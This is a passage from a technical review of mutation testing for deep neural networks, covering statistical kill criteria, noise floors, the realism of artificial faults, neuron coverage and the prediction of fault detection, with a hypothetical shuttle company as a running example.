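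The proposed replacement tests each image separately. Suppose 17 of 20 original copies classify an image correctly, but only 11 of 20 mutant copies do. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this unlikely if the mutation has no effect on that image. Here the probability is 0.082, so the image does not kill the mutant. If 18 original copies had been right, it would have been 0.031, and the image would have killed the mutant. One such image is enough to kill a mutant, and adding other images cannot undo that.

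This restores monotonicity but makes chance kills more likely, because a mutant can fail by luck on any of the thousands of images in a large test set. Suppose 100 images each had a 2 per cent chance of killing an unaltered retrained copy. If these chances were independent, the probability of at least one false kill would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. The proposal does not correct for this, but it lets users require more than one killing image. Engineers could choose that number by checking how many images "kill" an unaltered copy. The new rule has not yet been tested experimentally.

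### Variation among post-training mutants

Post-training mutants vary too, because most operators pick the weights or neurons to change at random. The network the operators alter is also one of many that the same training program could have produced. Before building MuFF, Kim and colleagues measured both effects on four systems, which recognise digits, identify speakers, estimate where a person is looking and predict steering angles. They applied each DeepMutation++ operator 20 times to one network, and once to each of 20 retrained networks. The disagreement rate was the share of training inputs that some of the 20 mutants got right and others got wrong.

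Across the 20 retrained networks, the average disagreement rate was 57.15 per cent. An input counts if even one mutant disagrees, so this figure cannot be compared with the 8.5 per cent for pairs of ordinary networks. The differences between operators are more informative. On the digit classifier, Gaussian fuzzing had a rate of 0.28 per cent with one original network and 1.11 per cent with 20, while inverting neurons had a rate above 96 per cent in both. A score that averages over these operators depends heavily on which ones the engineers include.

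Kim and colleagues then asked how many mutants it takes to get a stable estimate of average accuracy. They used the relative standard error:

RSE = σ / (μ × √k)

Here μ is the mean accuracy of k mutants and σ is the standard deviation of their accuracies. With a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, 20 mutants give an RSE of 5.6 per cent and 40 give 4.0 per cent. Kim and colleagues started with 20 mutants and added 20 at a time until the RSE fell below 5 per cent or they reached 100. The digit and speaker systems needed relatively few mutants. For the gaze and steering systems, most DeepMutation++ mutants were still unstable at 100.

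MuFF's own operators needed fewer mutants to stabilise. On the steering system, the weight inhibitor needed 21 on average and the neuron inhibitor 29. The five DeepMutation++ operators that alter weights or neurons needed between 84 and 105, with each failure to stabilise counted as 120. Even with its stability check, MuFF generated mutants 61 times faster than DeepCrime.

Stability alone doesn't make a mutant useful, since a mutant that barely differs from the original will be about as stable as the original. DeepMutation++'s operators for removing and duplicating layers needed only 20 mutants for stable results on the steering system, but they tended to produce mutants that no test could kill. MuFF's search discards such mutants.

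A 5 per cent limit is too loose for comparing similar networks. If the shuttle company's scores of 0.79 and 0.84 each had a standard error of 5 per cent, the difference of 0.05 between them would have a standard error of about 0.058.

### How noise hides a real relation

Random variation also limits how well a score can appear to predict anything. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between the things measured. If the random errors in two measures are unrelated to each other and to the true values, then:

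observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of criterion)

The attenuation formula describes how unrelated errors in two measures shrink the correlation between them. A correlation is the covariance of the two measures divided by the product of their standard deviations. The errors add nothing to the covariance on average, but they increase both standard deviations.

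Suppose the true correlation between a robustness score and a network's error rate in service is 0.8, the score has a reliability of 0.6 and the measured error rate has a reliability of 0.7. The observed correlation would be about 0.8 × √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.52, so the score would seem to account for 27 per cent of the variance in error rates instead of 64 per cent. With these reliabilities, even a perfect correlation would be observed as about 0.65.

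Reliability differed greatly between tasks in Le and Cao's data. They divided their 100 test images into halves and checked whether networks with more provably robust images in one half also had more in the other. The correlation between halves was at least 0.97 for the digit classifiers, but as low as 0.31 at one disturbance size for networks that detect frost in pictures of Mars. If 0.31 is the reliability of a 50-image score, its correlation with any other measure could not exceed about 0.56, on average.

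Reliability also falls as the networks under comparison become more alike. Suppose a network's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the true scores of a set of very different networks have a standard deviation of 0.06, the reliability is 0.06² / (0.06² + 0.02²) = 0.9. If the set is successive versions of one network, and their true scores have a standard deviation of 0.01, the reliability is 0.2.

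The formula does not explain every low correlation, because the score may simply be a poor indicator. It also fails if the errors in measuring the score and the error rate are related. When researchers compute both from the same small set of images, an unusual set can shift them together and make the correlation look too high.

### Setting a noise floor

Before comparing two versions, engineers should find out how far apart two scores can be when there has been no update. This is the noise floor, and they can estimate it as follows:

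1. Retrain the old version about 20 times with the same program and data but different seeds.
2. Score every copy with freshly made mutants, using the same operators, filters and test procedure as in the planned comparison.
3. Calculate the standard deviation s of the scores.
4. Treat a difference between two single networks as noise unless it exceeds 1.96 × √2 × s, or about 2.8s.

The factor √2 accounts for the variation in both scores, and 1.96 gives a range that contains about 95 per cent of chance differences if the scores are roughly normally distributed. If the shuttle company found s = 0.02, its noise floor would be about 0.055, and the rise from 0.79 to 0.84 would be within it. With s = 0.01, the floor would be 0.028 and the rise would exceed it. The company could also train several copies of each version and compare the averages, which divides the floor by the square root of the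 number of copies, so four copies of each would lower a floor of 0.055 to 0.028.

*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) presents a method for making image classifiers more accurate on damaged photographs, and its results show the benefit of repetition. With eight different seeds, accuracy on such photographs ranged from 34.2 to 37.6 per cent, against a single baseline figure of 32.9. The standard deviation is about 1.0, so the noise floor for comparing two single networks is about 2.8 points. The first seed's gain of 1.3 points would be unconvincing alone, but all eight networks beat the baseline.

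If the company only wants to know whether the new network is more robust than the old one, it can ignore the scores of retrained copies it will never release. The relevant noise then comes from the choice of mutants and test images, and the company can estimate it by rescoring the same two networks with new mutants and images. But it needs the retrained copies to tell whether the update caused the improvement or the new network just had a lucky seed. Le and Cao also warn against choosing the best of many seeds, because its advantage may disappear on other images, as their frost detectors suggest.

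The copies should go through the same kind of training as the update. If the company trained the new version starting from the old weights, it should train the copies from those weights too, using the old data. Copies trained from scratch would probably vary more, which could hide a real change. Even with twenty copies, s is only an estimate, and the true value could plausibly be almost 50% higher. The company should also set the floor before it scores the new version, so that nobody can adjust the number of copies or the choice of operators until the difference passes.

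## Whether artificial faults behave like real ones

A mutation-based score measures how a network behaves after artificial damage. Engineers can learn about real failures from it only if the inputs that expose the mutants also expose real faults. If the shuttle company's mutants fail mainly on images where no real fault would cause an error, the company could raise its score from 0.79 to 0.84 and still have just as many failures on the road.

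In ordinary software, researchers can compare artificial faults with real ones because projects keep records of the faults their developers have fixed. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 such faults from five Java programs and generated 230,000 mutants, which are copies of the programs with small artificial faults. For each real fault, they compared test suites that differed only by one test that exposed the fault, and checked whether that test also detected mutants the other tests missed. It did for 73 per cent of the faults. Another 10 per cent would have needed new or stronger mutation operators, and the remaining 17 per cent had no link to mutants.

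This standard is fairly lenient, since one suitable mutant per fault is enough. Gay and Salahirad used a stricter one in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, calling a mutant strongly coupled to a fault only if exactly the same tests failed on both, for the same reasons. Only 9.92 per cent of their 32,002 Java mutants were strongly coupled to a fault, although about half of the 144 faults had at least one such mutant. A few realistic mutants among many may be enough for grading a test set, but a fragility score averages over all the mutants, so it matters how realistic the typical one is.

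### Measuring realism

Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, made the first comparison of this kind for neural networks. They began with four public collections of 221 faults and kept 86 for which they could run both a faulty and a fixed version. They excluded faults that only crash the program, faults without test data and faults in tasks other than classification. Nineteen of the 86 faults come from the CleanML collection and are problems in the training data, such as duplicates or missing values. The other 67 come from DeepFD, DeepLocalize and defect4ML and are mistakes in the training program, such as an unsuitable loss function or too few epochs (passes through the training data).

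Ahmed and colleagues then made mutants of each fixed version, using DeepCrime for pre-training mutants and DeepMutation++ for post-training ones. They ran DeepMutation++ with its default settings five times on each trained copy, then once at each of five strengths, the highest of which altered every weight or neuron. The median number of mutants per fault was 153 with DeepCrime, 30 with DeepMutation++ at its default settings, and 16 with DeepMutation++ at the five strengths.

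They trained every faulty, fixed and pre-training mutant network five times to estimate killing probabilities (KP), with the fixed network as the original. Two measures compare the killing probabilities of a mutant M and the faulty network F, summed over all test inputs t:

coupling strength = Σ min(KP_M(t), KP_F(t)) / Σ KP_M(t)

overlap = Σ min(KP_M(t), KP_F(t)) / Σ max(KP_M(t), KP_F(t))

Coupling strength is the share of the mutant's failures that the real fault also produces. Overlap also counts the real fault's failures that the mutant lacks, so it reaches 1 only if the two fail on the same inputs equally often. Here is an invented example with five images:

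| Image | KP of mutant | KP of real fault | Smaller value | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

The coupling strength is 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.6, and the overlap is 0.6 / 3.0 = 0.2.

### Pre-training mutants came closer

For each fault, Ahmed and colleagues took the median over the mutants from each approach and noted which approach had the highest. Pre-training mutants led in most cases:

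| Collection | Faults | Pre-training led on coupling | Pre-training led on overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanML | 19 | 15 | 14 |
| DeepFD | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| DeepLocalize | 18 | 8 | 13 |
| defect4ML | 24 | 18 | 17 |
| All | 86 | 56 (65%) | 64 (74%) |

They also measured the differences with an effect size r, which is 1 if every difference favours pre-training mutants and 0 if the differences balance out. For coupling, r was 0.758 against DeepMutation++ with default settings and 0.467 with varied strengths. For overlap, r was 0.845 and 0.623, respectively. All four differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the two ways of running DeepMutation++ did not differ significantly from each other.

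The percentages in the table slightly favour pre-training mutants because Ahmed and colleagues counted every tie as a win for them. For seven faults, both measures were at or near zero, often because the task was so easy that nearly every mutant still made no errors. But even if all seven counted for pre-training, excluding them would lower its share on coupling only from 65 to 62 per cent.

Post-training mutants had higher coupling for the other 30 faults. Ahmed and colleagues argue that most of these cases are not real reversals, because the best pre-training mutants still matched the fault very closely. But the best of 153 mutants will usually match a fault more closely than the best of 16, even if the two tools are equally good. Medians are also more relevant than best matches to a score that averages over mutants.

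The advantage held across most pre-training operators. Most of the 18 that applied to enough faults had a median coupling strength above 0.5, and the best reached about 0.6. Among the post-training operators, blocking neurons did best, at about 0.5, and operators that remove, add or duplicate layers did worst. Overlap was much lower than coupling strength for both approaches, with medians of about 0.15 to 0.25 for pre-training operators and below 0.20 for post-training operators.

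Both approaches imitated faults in the training data less well than faults in the training program. On the CleanML faults, overlap stayed below 0.4. This could be a serious weakness for the shuttle company, since mislabelled or missing images can easily make a perception network go wrong.

### High coupling with low overlap

The invented mutant above has roughly the values that Ahmed and colleagues found for a good pre-training operator. Most of its failures also occur with the real fault, so a test that kills the mutant has a fair chance of exposing the fault. But the mutant reproduces only 0.6 / 2.6, or 23 per cent, of the fault's failures. Images 3 and 4 never kill the mutant, although the real fault causes failures on them in 60 and 40 per cent of runs, respectively.

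This asymmetry is tolerable when mutants are used to grade a test set, because tests that kill them at least target some of the places where real faults appear. When mutants are used to measure fragility, a high killing score on an image is stronger evidence of fragility than a low score is of robustness, because a real fault could still cause an error on an image that kills no mutants.

Some of the low overlap may come from the method. Five runs give a very rough estimate of each killing probability, and random errors reduce the smaller of two values and increase the larger. Suppose a mutant and a real fault behave identically, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of causing a failure on any given image in any run. Their true overlap is 1, but the measured overlap would be about 0.21 over five runs and about 0.46 over 20. Failures that occur in nearly every run are much less affected.

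The tools' filters also affect how closely mutants can match a real fault. Suppose the fixed network is 97 per cent accurate and the real fault reduces this to 50 per cent. Then at least 47 per cent of all images are ones that the fixed network gets right and the faulty one gets wrong. DeepMutation++ keeps only mutants that retain at least 90 per cent of the fixed network's accuracy, so they can fail on at most 12.7 per cent of images, and their overlap with the fault cannot exceed 12.7 / 47 = 0.27. DeepCrime's filter allows far more damage. Part of the gap between the tools could therefore come from the severity of their mutants rather than from whether they damage the network before or after training.

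A severe real fault can also inflate coupling strength, because if the network fails on almost every image, almost any mutant will score near 1. Difficult images also increase coupling, since many networks get them wrong for unrelated reasons. One of the operators with the highest coupling removes the validation data, which developers use to monitor training, not to set the weights directly. An unaltered retrained copy might therefore score fairly well too, but Ahmed and colleagues did not include one for comparison.

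Engineers could interpret these measures more easily with two reference values. For an upper value, they could compare two separately trained sets of copies of the same faulty network, to see how high the measures can go with so few runs. For a lower value, they could treat unaltered retrained copies as mutants, to see how much coupling and overlap arise without any mutation. A mutant with an overlap of 0.2 would look quite realistic if the lower and upper values were 0.05 and 0.3, but unrealistic if they were 0.18 and 0.9.

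### How real are the real faults?

The study also depends on the quality of its real faults. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024) examined 305 faults from five collections, including the three from which Ahmed and colleagues took their program faults. They checked whether the faulty code, the fix and the training data matched the original report, and whether the data were realistic. Only 47 faults (15.4 per cent) met all these conditions, including 2 of 36 from DeepFD, 11 of 38 from DeepLocalize and 29 of 68 from defect4ML. Ahmed and colleagues used their own selection criteria, so the share among their 67 program faults could differ.

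One of the mismatches concerns a digit classifier that was only 10 per cent accurate. Its developer asked for help on Stack Overflow, and according to the accepted answer, the cause was a line that mistakenly rescaled the training labels. Correcting it raised the accuracy to 95 per cent. But DeepFD's fixed version also has different activation functions and batch size (the number of examples per training step), neither of which was part of the accepted answer.

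Such changes are common because 84 per cent of the faults come from Stack Overflow, where posts often lack the full code or the data, so the people who build a collection have to fill the gaps themselves. Jahangirova and colleagues consider the result not very different from mutation by hand. Ahmed and colleagues may therefore have compared artificial faults, to some extent, with other artificial faults.

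Reproducing the faults is also difficult. After relaxing the data conditions for one collection, Jahangirova and colleagues tried to reproduce 90 faults and succeeded with 49. They also cite an earlier attempt that reproduced only nine of DeepFD's 58 faults, whereas Ahmed and colleagues used 25. The faults that researchers can still run years later may not be typical.

The 86 pairs are also not fully independent. DeepFD took 34 of its 52 original faults from the same sources as DeepLocalize, so some of the pairs are probably reconstructions of the same fault. This makes the significance tests look somewhat stronger than they are. DeepCrime may also have had an advantage, because its operators are based partly on a catalogue of real faults that DeepFD and defect4ML also used.

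Even so, Jahangirova and colleagues found that DeepCrime's operators could fully reproduce only 43 per cent of the faults in the three collections. DeepCrime makes one change at a time, while many real faults combine several, such as a wrong activation function and a wrong loss function. The coupling that Ahmed and colleagues measured therefore does not require a mutant to have the same cause as the fault.

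The networks are also very different from a shuttle's perception system. They have between 3 and 29 layers, and many classify handwritten digits or small photographs. CleanML supplies data but no neural networks, so Ahmed and colleagues trained a simple three-layer network and treated the best-performing cleaned data as the fixed version.

Forum questions also tend to concern faults that developers notice because training has plainly gone wrong, and a company would usually catch these long before release. The faults that matter most for deployment barely change test accuracy and appear only in unusual conditions. Nobody knows whether mutants resemble these faults as closely as they resemble the ones in forum questions.

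Neither measure accounts for the harm an error could cause. If the real fault makes the network label a pedestrian as a vehicle and the mutant makes it label the same pedestrian as empty road, both measures treat the two faults as behaving alike.

A company with a good archive of earlier versions could avoid several of these problems. The shuttle company could take faults its engineers have already found and fixed, retrain the faulty and fixed networks, and measure how closely its mutants match the real faults. A dozen faults from its own network would probably be more informative about its score than 86 from digit classifiers and forum posts, though they would still leave out faults nobody has discovered.

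### Selecting better mutants

If only some mutants are realistic, engineers might save time by making only those. Ahmed and Makedonski (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, tried this with DeepCrime's operators. They scored each mutant on realism, which they measured as overlap with the real fault, and on resistance, meaning how hard it is to kill:

resistance(m) = (1 − S) × (1 − Σ KP_m(t) × C(t) / Σ KP_m(t))

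S is the probability that a test input kills the mutant, averaged over all test inputs, and C(t) is the probability that input t kills a mutant, averaged over all mutants. A mutant is resistant if few inputs kill it and those inputs kill few other mutants. The mutant in the five-image example has S = 0.2. If C(t) were 0.3 for every image that kills it, its resistance would be 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

The two qualities were largely unrelated. Ahmed and Makedonski grouped the operator settings into 123 families, such as deleting between 5 and 15 per cent of the training data. They kept a family if at least 25 per cent of its mutants reached the median on both qualities. On 62 of the faulty and fixed pairs, 51 families met this criterion. They then applied this selection to the 24 held-back pairs from defect4ML.

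On the held-out pairs, the selection cut the number of mutants by 55.6 per cent, from 4,939 to 2,194. The share of mutants at or above the median on both resistance and realism rose from 22.1 to 26.6 per cent, although the number of such mutants fell from about 1,090 to 584. A random selection of the same size would have kept about 485 of them. The main benefit is still that there are fewer mutants to run, since the median resistance and realism barely changed.

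The held-out test was not completely separate either. Some faults in defect4ML came from DeepLocalize, which Ahmed and Makedonski used for the selection, and one artificial data set appears in DeepFD, DeepLocalize and defect4ML. The selection might do less well on faults from an entirely new source.

Selecting mutants for resistance is also questionable when measuring fragility. Hard-to-kill mutants help find gaps in a test set, but by definition they change few answers, so selecting them makes any network look steadier. The selection also dropped the operator that changes the number of epochs, although it had been one of the best for overlap and a badly chosen number of epochs is a common fault in the collections. A company measuring fragility would do better to select for realism alone, and it would need to use the same selection for both versions of its network.

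### The case for cheap mutants

Post-training mutants remain attractive because they take much less time to make. In the hours DeepCrime takes to make one mutant, the shuttle company could make hundreds by altering a trained network's weights. A large set of somewhat less realistic mutants may give a more useful score than a handful of realistic ones, particularly if the company has to test every update.

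The gap in realism also depends on the operator. The best operators that alter weights or neurons had median values similar to those of the weakest pre-training operators. As a compromise, Ahmed and colleagues suggest that teams with little computing time make a few pre-training mutants with the best operators and add post-training mutants that alter weights or neurons at varied strengths.

They did not test MuFF, the post-training tool that searches for mild but killable mutants, because it has only two operators and its paper was an unreviewed preprint when they designed the study. Kim and colleagues evaluated MuFF by its sensitivity to the quality of a test set:

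sensitivity = (score of strong test set − score of weak test set) / score of strong test set

The weak set contains only images that the network classifies with high confidence. Sensitivity is the relative drop in mutation score from the strong set to the weak set, so scores of 0.8 and 0.2 give a sensitivity of 0.75. MuFF's mutants were on average 25 percentage points more sensitive than DeepCrime's and 60 points more sensitive than DeepMutation++'s. This suggests that post-training mutants can be good at separating strong tests from weak ones, but it does not show that they fail on the same inputs as networks with real faults.

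Another argument for post-training mutants is specific to fragility. DeepCrime's mutants are newly trained networks, so their scores reflect what the training procedure tends to produce rather than the weights the company will release. Altering the finished weights tests the network that will run in the shuttles. Some post-training mutants also resemble changes that finished networks undergo, such as rounding weights to fit a smaller processor. None of the 86 faults is of this kind, so the realism study may undervalue post-training mutants for measuring fragility.

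### Doubts about the analogy with software

Panichella and Liem question whether many of these methods are mutation testing. They compare training a network to test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests first and then revise the program until it passes. The training data are the tests, the training algorithm is the programmer and the trained network is the program. Mislabelling some training data then changes the tests, whereas mutation testing is supposed to change the program and leave the tests alone.

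On this view, only post-training operators clearly fit the original method, because they alter the program itself. But Ahmed and colleagues later found that these operators produce less realistic mutants. Panichella and Liem had anticipated part of this problem when they pointed out that some operators make changes no training algorithm would make.

The objection is partly about terminology. A company can use mislabelled training data to find where its network is likely to fail, whatever the method is called. Coupling strength and overlap do not depend on the analogy either, because they compare only which inputs fail. But without the analogy, the company cannot apply the evidence from Java programs to its network. It needs evidence from neural networks, which so far consists mainly of 86 pairs with modest overlap.

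Panichella and Liem note that programmers usually improve software by making small changes to existing code, so a mutant with one small change resembles a plausible next version. Machine learning teams often replace the whole network, which Panichella and Liem liken to having independent teams write the program again from scratch. They suggest that in such cases it may make more sense to test the network only through its inputs and outputs. A mutant is a better model of the next version if the shuttle company trains that version from the old weights, because the new network may then stay fairly close to the old one.

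## Whether scores predict errors and resistance to attack

A score may not be useful even if the mutants are realistic. The shuttle company also needs to know whether better scores go with fewer errors or stronger resistance to attack when engineers measure those outcomes separately from the score. Researchers usually check this by calculating a correlation across many networks or test sets.

Two measures can rise together without following a straight line, so researchers often compare rankings instead of raw values. Kendall's rank correlation, τ, takes every pair of networks and checks whether the one with the higher score also has the better outcome:

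τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Here is an invented example, where a larger number in the last column means stronger resistance:

| Network | Score | Smallest successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 3/255 |
| B | 0.65 | 2/255 |
| C | 0.70 | 5/255 |
| D | 0.80 | 4/255 |

The four networks form six pairs. The two rankings disagree on the order of A and B and of C and D but agree on the other four pairs, so τ = (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33. τ ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Spearman's rank correlation, which uses the sizes of the differences in rank, gives 0.6 for the same data, so coefficients of different kinds are not directly comparable. A result from four networks is also very weak evidence, because two unrelated rankings of four things agree perfectly one time in 24.

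### Neuron coverage as a cautionary case

In ordinary software, code coverage is the share of a program's code that runs during testing. Tests cannot expose a mistake in a line they never run, so developers add tests to raise coverage. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a similar measure for neural networks called neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-neuron example in which coverage is 67 per cent with a threshold of 0 and 17 per cent with a threshold of 0.75.

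Several later tools searched for inputs that raise coverage, in the hope that retraining on them would make networks more robust. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) ran a large test of this idea in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 image classifiers, 14 on handwritten digits and 11 on small colour photographs. They attacked each one in three ways and retrained it separately on the images from each attack, producing another 75 networks. Their 25 metrics included eight kinds of coverage and two measures of robustness, the CLEVER score and the global Lipschitz constant. The CLEVER score estimates a distance within which no disturbance to the input changes the network's answer. The global Lipschitz constant limits how much the outputs can change for a given change in the input.

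Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score, with τ between −0.16 and −0.29. Without ties, a τ of −0.29 would mean that the network with higher coverage was less robust in about 65 per cent of pairs. Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. Of the other kinds of coverage, only one correlated positively with robustness, weakly and only on the photographs. Networks did not become more robust when retrained on attack images that raised coverage more.

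Dong and colleagues used the same test images for every network trained on the same data, so the differences in coverage came from the networks. Their results therefore do not quite test whether coverage is a good way to grade test sets. Differences in coverage between networks can be large. In *DeepXplore*, the same 10,000 digit images covered 57.7 per cent of one network, 76.4 per cent of another and 83.6 per cent of a third.

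When researchers pool networks of different designs, the overall correlation can have the opposite sign from the correlation within each design. Suppose three networks of one design have coverage of 50, 55 and 60 per cent and robust accuracy of 50, 55 and 60 per cent. Three networks of another design have coverage of 80, 85 and 90 per cent and robust accuracy of 20, 25 and 30 per cent. Within each design, τ is 1. Across all six networks, coverage and robust accuracy give the same order in the six pairs within a design and opposite orders in the nine pairs between designs, so τ is (6 − 9) / 15 = −0.2. That is within the range Dong and colleagues found. There is no evidence that this happened in their data, but they found that correlations varied between designs. Correlations in the GoogLeNet family, whose networks tend to have wider layers, were often opposite to those in two other families.

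Harel-Canada and colleagues varied the test sets as well. They generated 2,095 of them, with over 200,000 images in total, for eight networks, two of which predict steering angles. They started from two standard attack methods and added a term that rewards inputs for activating a layer's neurons more evenly, which raises coverage. They then compared coverage with three properties of the test sets:

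| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation with coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Success in making the network err | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| Realism of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of predicted labels | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The search had to cause errors and spread activation at the same time, which may explain some of the negative correlations. The study is therefore stronger evidence against maximising coverage than against measuring it. Harel-Canada and colleagues make a similar distinction. They report a lack of correlation, not causation, and do not call coverage useless.

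Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, studied retraining across eight networks and three data sets and found that accuracy under attack did not rise steadily with coverage. Retraining on images from coverage-guided searches protected networks against that kind of image but not against gradient attacks, which use the network's own error to calculate the most damaging change. Training on gradient attacks likewise gave no protection against the coverage-guided images. Testing with only one kind of attack could therefore have made a method appear to work well or to fail, depending on the attack.

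Two studies from 2022 reached similar conclusions about coverage. One of them, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the work of Yan and colleagues and confirmed that coverage-driven methods are less effective than gradient-based ones. As in the original work, training on gradient attacks did not repair the defects that coverage-driven methods had uncovered.

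The other study used a network much closer to the shuttle company's. Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, worked with a detector that finds people in crowded scenes. They altered images, kept those on which detection became much worse, and retrained the detector on them. For some of the retrained detectors, they kept only images that also raised coverage. Retraining helped in every case, but the coverage requirement did not:

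| Images used for retraining | Average gain on attacked images, with coverage requirement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural changes, such as brightness | 60.25% | 63.46% |
| Adversarial changes | 63.50% | 67.19% |

The small advantage of the detectors trained without the requirement is probably noise. Each row has only two such detectors, and the two in the first row differed by about 10 points, although their thresholds for a serious drop in performance also differed.

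The early tools found many errors even though coverage is a poor guide to them. According to *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), the likely reason is that the tools were searching for adversarial examples, which are easy to find almost everywhere, and high coverage had little to do with it.

Later coverage measures no longer count neurons one at a time. Surprise coverage compares the network's internal response to each test input with its responses to the training data, and measures how much of the range from familiar to unusual the test set covers. Input distribution coverage ignores the tested network and counts how many combinations of image features the test set contains. Neural Coverage, introduced in 2023, uses the distribution of outputs in each layer. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) criticise it in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage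 for DNN Testing"* because adding tests can lower the score and the order of the tests affects it. They also doubt the ranking of test sets that was treated as correct in Neural Coverage's original evaluation. If such a ranking is wrong, a new score can look valid simply because it agrees with the ranking.

### Predicting fault detection from mutation scores

There is better evidence for mutation scores, at least as grades for test sets. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues studied how many of a network's faults a test set can detect. They tested eight combinations of seven networks and six image sets, with test accuracies between 77 and 96 per cent. They could not measure fault detection by counting errors, because one fault can cause many errors.

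They therefore ran each network on its training images, collected the images it got wrong and used a separate network to group those with similar features. Each group stands for one fault, and a test set detects the fault if it contains at least one image from the group:

fault detection rate = groups with at least one image in the test set / all groups

Suppose a network's errors fall into ten groups. A test set with 30 images from one group and one image from each of three others has a fault detection rate of 0.4. The real networks had between 191 and 3,118 groups each.

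The method, called TEASMA, then has four steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the training images, 300 at each size, from subsets that detect almost no faults to subsets that detect nearly all.
2. Calculate the mutation score and the fault detection rate of every subset.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the fault detection rate from the mutation score.
4. Calculate the mutation score of a new test set and use the curve to predict its fault detection rate, with a 95 per cent prediction interval.

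The fourth step does not need correct labels, so engineers can check whether a set of images is good enough before paying people to label it.

The way engineers count killed mutants strongly affects how closely mutation scores correlate with fault detection. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues used post-training mutants from DeepMutation++ and calculated the Spearman correlation between each score and the fault detection rate on the training subsets. For the class-based score, the correlation was at least 0.98 in all eight combinations. For the standard score, which counts a mutant as killed if at least one image kills it, the correlation ranged from 0.45 to 0.92. For the average killing score, it was always below 0.1.

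They then tested the fitted curves on images that the networks had not been trained on. With the class-based score, R², the share of the variation in actual fault detection rates that the predictions account for, was between 0.94 and 0.99. R² can be high even if every prediction is too low by the same proportion, so they also calculated the typical size of the error, which averaged 0.09. A prediction of 0.70 could easily correspond to an actual rate of 0.61 or 0.79. The average error was 0.17 for the better version of surprise coverage and 0.18 for input distribution coverage. In seven of the eight combinations, the mutation-based predictions tended to be too low, which is the safer direction. On the digits, for example, a predicted rate of 0.5 corresponded to an actual rate of about 0.6.

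### Why equal scores need not mean equal fault detection

These good predictions came from a separate curve for each network, and the curves differed greatly. A mutation score of 0.8 corresponded to a fault detection rate of 0.2 for a network that reads house numbers and 0.8 for one that classifies clothing. Only one of the eight curves was a straight line. In the others, the score at first rose much faster than the fault detection rate, because the first mutants were easier to kill than the faults were to detect.

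A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose 1 per cent of images kill any given combination of mutant and class, and 0.2 per cent of images belong to any given group of errors. With n random images, the expected values are:

mutation score = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

fault detection rate = 1 − 0.998ⁿ

With 160 images, the mutation score is 0.80 but the fault detection rate is 0.27. If each group of errors in another network contained 1 per cent of the images, the same score would go with a detection rate of 0.80. A rule such as "0.8 is adequate" therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed detection rate. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues point out that engineers have to fit the curve again after every update, because both the mutants and the errors change. If the shuttle company's test images have a mutation score of 0.8 on both versions of its network, they may still detect most of the faults in one version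 and few in the other.

Under the model, the very high correlations could also reflect subset size rather than the quality of the score. Larger subsets kill more mutants and contain more kinds of error, so both measures rise with the number of images. Almost any score that grows with test set size would then correlate strongly with fault detection. Input distribution coverage, for example, takes no account of the network, yet its correlation with the fault detection rate on the training subsets was at least 0.99. The average killing score does not grow with test set size, and its correlation was near zero.

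Researchers could separate the two explanations by checking whether, among subsets of equal size, those with higher mutation scores still detect more faults. They could also predict the fault detection rate from the number of images alone, then measure how much the mutation score improves the prediction. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues compared four kinds of score, none of which was the number of images alone. The mutation score did transfer best from training images to test images, so it probably contains some information beyond size. But a company choosing between two test sets of 5,000 images each cannot assume that a correlation of 0.98 applies to its choice.

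TEASMA also depends on the training and test images being alike. The groups come from errors on the training data, and the actual fault detection rate counts only groups for which the test images include at least one error. If the shuttle company collected all its images in summer, none of the groups would represent errors caused by snow, and the predicted rate could be close to 1 for a test set with no winter images. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues did not consider differences that make accuracy poor, because the network would then need retraining anyway. But a serious weakness may barely affect accuracy. If 2 per cent of test images show snow and the network gets half of those wrong, accuracy drops by about one percentage point.

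A network that fit its training data perfectly would leave no errors to group, but the eight networks got between 3 and 11 per cent of their training images wrong.

### When two scores agree

Mutation scores take a long time to calculate, so researchers look for cheaper substitutes. Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Space Class Dispersion*, proposed one that uses the numbers in a classifier's last layer before it converts them into probabilities. The training images of each class have an average position in this space, the class centre. For each class i, the measure is the mean distance of the test images from their centre:

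LSCDᵢ = Σ distance(centre of class i, image) / number of test images in class i

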